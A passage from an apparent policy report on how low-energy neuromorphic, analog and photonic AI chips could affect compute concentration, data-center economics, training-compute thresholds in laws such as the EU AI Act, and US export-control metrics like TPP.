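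Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated over the same period. Epoch AI estimates that five companies owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also finds that Anthropic and OpenAI are increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole. Falling costs didn't cause this concentration by themselves, but they haven't prevented it.

Dwarkesh Patel attributes the trend to strong economies of scale. A developer pays once to train a model and can spread that cost over all its customers. As evidence, he notes that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year and its compute only threefold. But part of that difference must come from higher profit margins, which he puts at 40% in 2025 and probably above 80% in 2026 for inference on the company's Fable model. At these margins, electricity would make up less than 2% of what a customer pays,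 and competition between developers would affect prices far more than energy savings would.

### What DeepSeek's efficiency shows

The best-known test of these arguments came from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. It put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million, assuming GPUs rent for $2 an hour. Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* notes that this isn't the full cost, and DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research and experiments. After DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, some commentators suggested that very large data centers might no longer limit progress, according to CSIS's *The AI Power Surge*.

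Construction continued anyway. Some months later, Latitude Media reported that the alarm in the American industry had faded, that gas turbines were on back order and that training new models was taking more energy than before. Both effects that Pilz and colleagues describe were visible. DeepSeek reached a level of performance that had recently cost much more, and the largest developers could apply similar methods with far more chips.

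DeepSeek's example is only partial evidence about low-energy hardware. Its savings came mostly from software and model design, which other companies could copy and use on GPUs they already owned. That made existing data centers more useful, whereas a new kind of chip would compete with them, and companies would have to wait for a factory to make it. DeepSeek's methods also reduced the number of GPU-hours, which lowers spending on chips, buildings and electricity together. An energy saving mainly lowers spending on electricity, the smallest of the three.

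The growth in spending since then does not measure the rebound from lower prices either, because models also became much more capable. Customers would probably have bought more AI even at the old prices. An energy-saving chip that ran the same models would not raise demand in this way.

### Who would own the new chips

A breakthrough might move the advantage to the company that owned the patents or the factories. The owner could sell chips to everyone, as Nvidia does, or keep them mainly for itself, as Google did with its early TPUs. If it priced them just below equivalent GPUs, it would keep most of the savings as profit. Its customers' costs would hardly change, so competition between AI developers would stay much as it is.

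Chip factories may be harder to replace than patents. Dwarkesh Patel splits the roughly threefold annual growth in AI compute into 1.4-fold from better chip technology, 1.2-fold from new factories and 1.8-fold from AI chips taking over production lines that served other devices. He expects growth from these takeovers to run out soon, since he projects that AI chips will use 86% of the output of one leading 3-nanometre process by the end of 2027. A shortage of the machines that print the finest circuits will limit new factories until at least 2030.

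Analog hardware could avoid that shortage, since HERMES and Mythic's chip both used older processes, but it could create a new shortage of capacity to make memory with many stacked layers. A 300-millimetre wafer is about 70,000 square millimetres, so at the density estimated for IBM's flash arrays, each copy of a trillion-weight model would need about three wafers. Thousands of copies would use significant capacity at a sizeable flash factory, and the few companies that can make such memory would have strong bargaining power.

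Today's leaders could also buy access to rival hardware. Nvidia has already done so by licensing Groq's technology, and a large AI developer could reserve a factory's output years ahead. A startup with a superior chip would probably get its best offers from the companies it had hoped to overtake. The advantage would shift to a newcomer only if it could raise enough money to refuse those offers, or if regulators blocked the deals.

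### What would happen to existing data centers

If new hardware were much better, the owners of existing data centers could lose a lot of money. They might still keep their GPUs running, because a site that is already paid for is worth operating as long as its revenue exceeds its operating cost. In Epoch AI's cost model, operation accounts for $0.9 billion of the $8.5 billion total annual cost. The old chips would therefore be worth running until the full cost of computing on new hardware fell to about a ninth of the present level.

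Energy savings alone can't achieve that, but they could still make a site unprofitable. Suppose a site earns just enough to cover its costs, and rivals with new chips push prices down by 25%. Its revenue falls from $8.5 billion to about $6.4 billion a year. After operating costs, $5.5 billion remains to pay for buildings and equipment that cost $7.6 billion a year. The owner keeps the site open but loses $2.1 billion a year. A company that had borrowed heavily could go bankrupt, and a buyer could then run the same GPUs profitably at a lower price.

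Owners short of power, however, might scrap old GPUs that still worked, because each one would take up electrical capacity that could run several new chips. The servers would lose their value early, but the building and its grid connection would become more valuable. Epoch AI calculates that replacing the equipment after only three years would raise the annual cost of a one-gigawatt site to about $13 billion.

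The risk of stranded assets has grown with the size of the investment. According to Epoch AI, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. For now, GPU rents are rising, whereas they would fall if the equipment were becoming stranded. A breakthrough would also take years to reach mass production, giving owners time to earn back much of what they spent on current equipment.

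### Hardware that can only run models

The consequences depend heavily on what the new hardware can do. If it can run models but not train them, it helps most where customers already use a lot of AI. The table uses Epoch AI's spending figures for Anthropic and two Chinese developers.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
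| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Saving if serving cost a tenth as much | 25% | 11% | 3% |

Anthropic would save about $2.4 billion, enough to increase its compute for research and training by 59%, while Z.ai would save about $8 million. An inference breakthrough could therefore widen the gap between developers, even if they all paid the same price for the new chips. Companies that run other developers' free models would also benefit, because they use most of their compute to serve customers.

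Chips with permanently fixed weights would give large companies an even greater advantage, because every new model needs new hardware. Liu and colleagues estimate that each new set of weights would cost $44 million, which is about 4 cents per user for a service with a billion users but $440 per user for one with 100,000. Small companies could still buy a chip containing somebody else's model, much as they buy other software.

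### Hardware that can also train

Cheaper training would have the widest effects, if engineers could overcome the problems with rewriting analog weights. It would lower the cost of entry for universities and small companies and let the leaders attempt larger models. But developers would still have to pay their staff, so making all the computation ten times cheaper would reduce the total cost of development by a factor of two or three, based on the cost shares that Cottier and colleagues found for four models.

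The leaders would probably spend the savings on more training. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016. At that rate, after a tenfold fall in the price of computation, the largest runs would return to their earlier cost in about two years and eight months. Followers would have gained access to today's capabilities, but the newest ones would again be out of reach.

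### Hardware for small devices only

A breakthrough that worked only in phones, cars and sensors would hardly affect the race to build the best model. It would matter to device makers, for whom saving power is worth far more than the electricity saved. A phone has a small battery and can't get rid of much heat, so a tenfold cut in energy use could let it run a model it otherwise couldn't.

Users could then do simple tasks without sending data to a cloud company. The largest AI developers would lose some revenue, and device makers would have more suppliers to choose from. The developers would keep the work that needs a large model, which probably brings in most of the money. This outcome is the most likely of these because the evidence for neuromorphic chips is so far strongest in this market.

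### Hardware that can't run today's models

Some designs, such as networks of coupled oscillators, would need a new kind of model. If such a design succeeded, existing weights and GPU software would lose much of their value, and a newcomer could start almost level with the leaders. Wright and colleagues attribute much of the success of AlexNet and the transformer to how well they suit GPUs. Different ideas might work best on a different machine, and those ideas could come from outside the companies that lead now.

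The leading companies would keep their data, researchers and customers, and they could pay for more experiments on the new hardware than anyone else. They could also wait for a startup to find a model that worked, then copy the approach or buy the company. A newcomer's head start would last longest if the hardware was difficult to manufacture and the newcomer controlled the supply.

Chips that must each be trained separately to work around their own defects, as in Hinton's "mortal computation", could weaken the advantage of scale more directly. A company with a thousand times as many chips would need a thousand times as many training runs. No company using such chips could spread the cost of one training run over all its users, so the chips would be competitive only where the energy each one saved over its lifetime was worth more than the cost of training it.

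## How laws and export controls count computing power

Laws that single out large AI models count the operations used to train them, so a chip that does the same operations with less energy doesn't change the count. US export controls rate each chip by how much arithmetic it can do, and today's neuromorphic and analog chips fall below the limits. But an older part of the same control list includes "neural computers" and "optical computers" regardless of their speed.

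### Training thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (calculations in the format computers normally use for decimals). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the duties that follow, which include assessing and reducing the risk and reporting serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, sets a higher threshold of 10^26 operations and includes later fine-tuning in the total. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also uses 10^26. A 2023 US executive order used the same threshold until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, although Kashif and colleagues still list the order as binding.

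For most language models, anyone who knows the number of weights and the amount of training text can estimate the total:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Patel and Singh apply this formula to Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. They get 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a little under the EU threshold. GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3.1 × 10^23, and public estimates put GPT-4 at around 10^25.

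The formula doesn't depend on the chip. If Meta had trained the same model on hardware that used a hundredth of the energy, the total would still have been 6.3 × 10^24. If Meta had used the savings to train a larger model, the total would have gone up.

### Counting operations on unusual hardware

Kashif and colleagues call compute thresholds "inapplicable" to neuromorphic hardware because it works with sparse spikes and needs very few floating-point operations. Their main example, IBM's test of NorthPole running a language model with 3 billion weights, doesn't support this claim because the test measured inference, whereas the thresholds count training compute. They also suggest that NorthPole performed about a hundred times fewer operations than the H100, but both chips ran versions of the same model and needed roughly 6 billion operations per token. NorthPole saved energy by using less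 of it for each operation.

Counting does get harder as a machine departs further from ordinary arithmetic.

| Hardware | What a regulator could count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Digital chip without spikes | Integer operations | The EU threshold refers to floating-point operations |
| Crossbar | Multiply-accumulates in each matrix product | One product may take several reads |
| Spiking chip | Spikes multiplied by the connections each one reaches | The total depends on how spikes represent numbers |
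| Oscillators or patterned glass | Operations in an equivalent digital simulation | The total depends on how detailed the simulation is |

A crossbar's computation is fairly easy to count, because each matrix product corresponds to a known number of multiply-accumulates. The formula for language models therefore works for a crossbar as well as for a GPU, provided that regulators count completed matrix products and ignore how many times the chip reads its cells.

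Using spikes can raise or lower the count. A unit that sends five spikes per value causes five additions instead of one multiplication and one addition, so the count rises 2.5-fold. At 0.24 spikes per value, the lowest rate that Davidson and Furber cite, the count falls to about an eighth of what it would be without spikes. Skipping zeros can also reduce the count. If a training run nominally took 5 × 10^25 operations and the chip skipped 90% of them, it would perform 5 × 10^24, half the EU threshold. A GPU that skipped the same operations would get the same reduction.

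Operations are hardest to count in machines that compute through their own dynamics. Unconventional AI's largest simulated network has about 268 million couplings. A digital simulation would update those couplings 27 billion times with 100 time steps, or 2.7 trillion times with 10,000. A physical version has no time steps, so a regulator would have to choose a step size, and that choice could change the count a hundredfold.

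The EU law defines a floating-point operation as one that involves floating-point numbers, so a developer could argue that a crossbar, which adds electric currents, performs none. California's law refers to "integer or floating-point operations", which covers NorthPole's arithmetic but not the adding of currents. Lawmakers could close this gap by adding "or equivalent". The European Commission's 2025 guidelines already let developers estimate the number of operations from a model's design and training data, a method that works for any hardware that multiplies matrices. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above it.

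For now these difficulties are mostly theoretical, because developers still train large models on digital accelerators. A single Loihi 2 chip at its full published rate would take more than 9,000 years to perform 10^25 operations. Most neuromorphic devices fall below the thresholds because they are small, and the thresholds are meant to exclude small systems.

Kashif and colleagues make a stronger case about chips that keep learning after they are sold. A training threshold relies on training ending at some point, so that someone can add up the total. If a million devices each kept changing their own weights, a regulator would have to decide whether they were one model or a million, and when to stop counting. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, raises a similar problem with ordinary AI services, where developers update the models'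 weights almost weekly.

### Power as a clue to hidden training

Low-energy hardware would do more to weaken methods for checking whether developers report their training honestly. Ansari points out that the EU, the US order and the UK's voluntary scheme all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Monitoring electricity use is one possible check, since large training runs draw high, steady power for weeks. Infrared images can also reveal the heat from an undeclared data center.

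At the H100's peak 16-bit efficiency, 10^25 operations take about 2 gigawatt-hours, or 830 kilowatts for 100 days. A real run needs more because chips rarely work at their peak. On hardware ten times as efficient, the same run would take about 83 kilowatts. That is roughly half the power used to train BLOOM, a 2022 language model that Ansari estimates used 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. A load that small would be hard to notice in an ordinary commercial building.

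An inspector who estimated the number of operations from electricity use would also get the wrong answer without knowing which chips were used. If the chips were ten times as efficient as assumed, the estimate would be a tenth of the true figure. The same error could affect EU decisions, because the EU's AI Act lets officials use a model's estimated training energy as one indicator of how much computation its training took.

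Power monitoring is already crude. Ansari finds no published study of how often it would misclassify other work, such as climate simulation, as AI training. Another method uses software to detect AI training from a computer's activity, and has reached 95% accuracy with cooperative users. One suggested signal is the share of a chip's instructions that are multiply-accumulates, but this wouldn't work on a machine that doesn't run instructions.

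### How US export controls rate a chip

US export controls measure what a chip can do per second, whereas training thresholds add up what a developer has done in total. The main entry for AI chips on the US control list is number 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula for total processing performance (TPP):

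TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bits per input)

TPP is a chip's TOPS multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it processes. If a chip handles several number formats, the highest result counts, excluding any gains from sparsity. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. That area includes only logic made with non-planar transistors, the raised, three-dimensional kind that most manufacturers adopted at around 16 or 14 nanometres.

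The current limits, as published in August 2026 in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, form two tiers.

| TPP | Performance density | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Upper |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Upper |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Lower |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Lower |

Below a TPP of 4,800, the limits apply only to chips that the maker designs or markets for data centers. Exports to China need a license in both tiers, with some exceptions. The density test makes it harder for sellers to replace one restricted chip with several small ones that each stay under 4,800. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) announced this structure in October 2023 as a simpler replacement for the previous year's limits. By then, Nvidia had designed chips for China that stayed just outside the original rules.

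### Four chips against the limits

The table applies the formula to four chips discussed earlier. The throughput figures for Loihi 2, HERMES and the H100 come from Katti and colleagues and exclude the H100's gain from sparsity. NorthPole's figure comes from IBM's total for a rack of 288 cards. The die areas are approximate.

| Chip | TOPS | Bits | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Restricted under 3A090? |
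|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes, upper tier |
| IBM NorthPole | 399 | 4 | about 1,600 | 800 | 2.0 | No |
| IBM HERMES, fast mode | 63.1 | 8 | 505 | 144 | 3.5 | No |
| Intel Loihi 2 | 33.9 | 8 | 271 | 31 | 8.7 | No |

Only the H100 exceeds the limits. Loihi 2 is dense enough for the upper tier, but no limit applies below a TPP of 1,600. Its TPP would be only about 1,085 even if regulators used 32 bits, the length of the longest numbers its messages can carry. NorthPole's TPP is almost exactly 1,600, and at that level its density is too low for either tier.

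HERMES falls outside 3A090 because it is small. If IBM built an 800-square-millimetre version with the same density, its TPP would be about 2,800, and the lower tier would cover it if IBM marketed it for data centers. A chip with the same performance but older, planar transistors would have no area that counts towards density. Only the TPP limit of 4,800 would clearly apply to that chip, so 3A090 would probably not cover it.

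The limits apply to each chip separately, no matter how many chips a buyer connects. Matching the TPP of one H100 takes about 10 NorthPole chips, 31 HERMES chips or 58 Loihi 2 chips. Intel's Hala Point system has a combined TPP equal to about 20 H100s, but none of its chips reaches a limit.

TPP can also understate how useful a chip is for generating text, because it measures arithmetic speed but not memory speed. In IBM's test, NorthPole generated about five times as many tokens per unit of TPP as an H100 serving 16 users. Its advantage over an older A100 serving 64 users was less than twofold, so the result depends on how fast each user needs a reply.

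A separate paragraph of the US rules restricts high-bandwidth memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to build a competitive GPU, but it has little effect on a chip that stores its weights beside its arithmetic units and has no high-bandwidth memory. If such chips ever hold enough weights for a leading model, they could weaken this restriction, one of the more effective ones, without exceeding any limit.

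3A090 covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units", so it may not cover every analog chip. HERMES has digital circuits around its crossbars, and the rule adds up the performance of all processing units on a chip, so HERMES's analog arithmetic probably counts. A note to the entry also names neural processors and in-memory processors. But a purely analog or optical chip might have no digital processing unit, and its signals might have no definite number of bits to put into the formula. Another entry, 4A090, explicitly includes analog computers, but only if they contain chips that exceed the 3A090 limits.

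### Neural and optical computers on the control lists

Kashif and colleagues suggest that export controls based on compute may miss neuromorphic chips entirely. The performance limits do exclude the chips tested above, but entry 4A004 of the same list covers "neural computers" and "optical computers" with no minimum performance. The UK's control list has the same entry, because both lists follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports with military uses among more than 40 countries, not including China.

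The eCFR defines neural computers as devices that mimic neurons and whose hardware can change the weights and number of their connections in response to earlier data. Loihi 2, which can learn on the chip, appears to fit. NorthPole and HERMES probably don't, since they run weights that engineers load from outside. Because the definition depends on how a machine learns, it could cover a small research chip while leaving out a much more capable one.

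The list defines an optical computer as one that uses light to represent data and has logic elements made of directly coupled optical devices. An interferometer mesh might qualify, but many photonic processors convert signals back to electronic form between layers, so whether a processor qualifies could depend on its design. The list also has an entry for "neural network integrated circuits", again without a performance limit. Read literally, this entry would cover the AI circuits in ordinary phones, so officials presumably apply it more narrowly.

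Some export control entries cover analog-to-digital converters, which most crossbars need. The limit for assemblies with 8-bit converters is 1.3 billion samples per second. The converters on IBM's flash array need only about 3 million, because each read takes 360 nanoseconds. A crossbar chip can have thousands of converters, but the limit applies to the fastest single channel unless several channels take turns sampling the same signal. The converter restrictions are therefore unlikely to affect this kind of chip.

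### Why older factories matter

The United States also restricts chip manufacturing, because a country that can't buy restricted chips may try to make its own. Chip factories that use a 16/14-nanometre process or newer must presume that a logic chip falls in the upper tier of 3A090. They can overcome this presumption in several ways, such as providing a statement from an approved designer, or packaging the chip outside China and showing that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The H100 has 80 billion, according to Ansari, while NorthPole has 22 billion.

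Many alternative chips, including SpiNNaker2, TrueNorth, BrainScaleS-2 and Mythic's first product, use processes of 22 to 65 nanometres, which face fewer restrictions. HERMES and NorthPole fall within the restricted range, at 14 and 12 nanometres, but Chinese factories can already make chips at that level. Moving computation into a memory cell or a beam of light makes small transistors less important, which gives a country cut off from the newest factories a reason to be interested in these designs.

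Older processes don't yet offer a practical way around the controls, because analog chips made with them store so few weights. The HERMES chips needed for a trillion-weight model would fill nearly 500 silicon wafers, while the H100s needed to hold it would fill less than a fifth of one, not counting their memory chips. A country short of advanced chips would therefore need far more factory capacity to use analog chips instead.

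Stacked flash could change this calculation, because at its estimated density the same model would need only about three wafers. The IBM and Micron design has 48 layers of memory cells, whereas US rules on advanced memory factories start at 128 layers. The Chinese company YMTC already makes flash with more than 200 layers, though it would still have to develop the converters and analog circuits. Among the designs with published measurements, stacked flash would threaten the controls most if it worked.

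### Chinese programmes

China has large research programmes in all of these technologies. In August 2025, Zhejiang University unveiled a neuromorphic computer called Darwin Monkey, with 960 of its own Darwin 3 chips, about 2 billion artificial neurons and more than 100 billion connections. It draws around 2,000 watts. The university presented it both as a tool for simulating animal brains and as a new basis for AI. If each connection corresponds to one 8-bit weight, the external memory of one H100 could hold most of the weights, and that of two H100s could hold them all. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to what the machine could do as an AI computer.

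In 2023, a Tsinghua University team described a memristor chip that could adjust its weights as it learned. Another Tsinghua team's photonic (light-based) chip, Taichi, reached a reported 160 TOPS/W in 2024. That is about 57 times the H100's peak 8-bit efficiency without sparsity, but Taichi ran image-recognition and generation tasks far smaller than running a modern language model. Peking University made the phase-change chip for medical imaging described earlier.

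It is hard to tell how far Chinese officials see such work as a way around the controls. In May 2021 Liu He, then a vice-premier, chaired a meeting on potentially disruptive chip technologies for the "post-Moore era", when shrinking transistors will no longer bring large gains. The United States had already restricted sales to Huawei, but its first broad controls on AI chips were more than a year away. Official interest in alternatives therefore predates the AI chip controls, though they may have increased it. Any country would also want to use less electricity.

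### Do the controls encourage alternatives?

Ball, a policy researcher, argues that export controls give rivals a reason to build a separate computing industry. Each additional restriction, such as requiring a tracking device on exported chips, would strengthen that incentive. He says the controls seem to have worked reasonably well at first but led China to redouble its investment in chips. He expects an alternative industry to emerge eventually, after which compute would no longer be a useful tool of foreign policy.

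The incentive favours conventional chips at least as much as unusual ones. A Chinese company that builds a GPU-like accelerator can run existing models with modest changes to their software, while one that builds a spiking or analog machine also has to solve the problems of capacity, accuracy and training. Sastry and colleagues also note a counterargument that China was pursuing independence in chips well before October 2022. If so, the controls changed the pace of its efforts more than their direction.

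In 2024, Sastry and colleagues considered unusual hardware only briefly. They expected neuromorphic chips to be useful mainly for inference and to depend on the silicon supply chain for the time being, and they regarded optical computing as mostly speculative. Little since then has contradicted them. In 2026, Patel and Singh concluded that neither neuromorphic nor photonic computing was ready for production at the scale of leading models.

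Governing AI through compute works best when a given capability takes a lot of computation, when computation is expensive and when it requires a large data center. Gradual improvements in algorithms weaken the first condition, and gradual improvements in hardware weaken the other two. Low-energy chips would add to this trend, but algorithms are probably the greater threat to training thresholds because they reduce the number of operations, which is what the thresholds count. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a tenfold reduction takes about seven months to two years.

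Sastry and colleagues also recommend leaving consumer devices and non-AI chips out of compute regulation, to protect privacy and avoid burdening ordinary users. They estimate that only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was a data-center AI chip. The exemption is sensible while small devices can run only small models, but if low-energy chips let a phone or a robot run a dangerous model, it would exempt that hardware too. Sastry and colleagues accept that some risky capabilities will spread to hardware that nobody can regulate, and suggest using the large, regulated systems to prepare defenses first.

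This risk is greatest for inference. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few. Preventing a dangerous model from being trained is therefore much easier than containing it afterwards. Efficient inference chips would make containment even harder, even if every training run still used GPUs in a monitored data center.

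### Possible remedies

**Capability tests** don't require regulators to count computing power, because they measure what a model can do, whatever hardware it runs on. The EU can already consider capabilities when it designates a model. But nobody can test a model before training it, and Barnett argues that once a model exists, other countries could not verify that its owner had deleted every copy. A compute threshold can identify a large project before it starts, so it is useful as a first filter even if regulators then use test results to decide what to do.

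Kashif and colleagues propose **energy-based metrics** as a replacement. Makers of AI chips for small devices would have to publish the energy their chips use to produce one output on a standard benchmark. This would help buyers, but it is a poor measure of risk, because a dangerous model doesn't become safer when it runs on less electricity. A limit on total energy would be worse, because the most efficient systems would count as the smallest. Published energy figures could still help inspectors estimate a site's maximum output. If a site draws 1 megawatt and its machines use 1 joule per token, it can generate at most a million tokens per second.

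For devices that keep learning, Kashif and colleagues suggest monitoring the share of weights that change over a set period. A sudden rise could reveal new learning or tampering. This should work on digital chips, which can record each update, but it would be less reliable on phase-change chips, whose weights drift even without updates.

**Metering on the chip** would let a regulator check a developer's figures directly. Ansari describes a proposal for security circuits of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, which would deduct every authorized calculation from an allowance. Ten thousand of them would occupy less than 1% of an H100. No working version exists, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide adoption. On a crossbar, counting could be simple because every read of a given grid does the same number of multiply-accumulates. The circuit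 would only need to count reads and adjust for how many the chip uses per product. On oscillator hardware, the circuit could at least record how long the machine ran.

**Updated control lists** could set limits based on the properties that make unusual hardware useful. One model is the US entry for quantum computers, which combines the number of quantum bits with their error rate, so that a machine with more bits is controlled even if it makes more errors. An entry for in-memory chips could combine the number of weights a chip can hold, the precision of its results and the time it takes to use every weight once. HERMES, with 4 million weights, would fall far below any sensible limit, while a flash chip with 4 billion might not. Such definitions can still leave gaps. The quantum entry, for example, excludes annealing machines like the D-Wave computer that researchers have trained with equilibrium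 propagation.

Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds and lists at least once a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security may lack the expertise to do this, and Ball describes it as underfunded and dependent on outdated computer systems. He would rather regulate the companies that develop the most advanced AI, whatever models or machines they use. This would avoid most of the technical questions about counting computing power, but a regulator would still need a way to notice a new company or a secret government project.

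**Monitoring factories** depends on very few of them being able to make leading AI chips. Barnett considers it much easier than finding chips that have already been sold. He thinks it unlikely that a new manufacturing method will soon make large factories unnecessary, since past methods took decades to mature. But analog chips could weaken this approach without a new method if they are made at 28 to 65 nanometres, because many more companies can make chips at those sizes than at 3. The densest analog designs would still depend on stacked flash, which only a handful of companies produce in volume, so regulators could monitor those companies if large analog chips became practical. One of them, YMTC, is Chinese, so the United States would need China's cooperation to inspect its factories.
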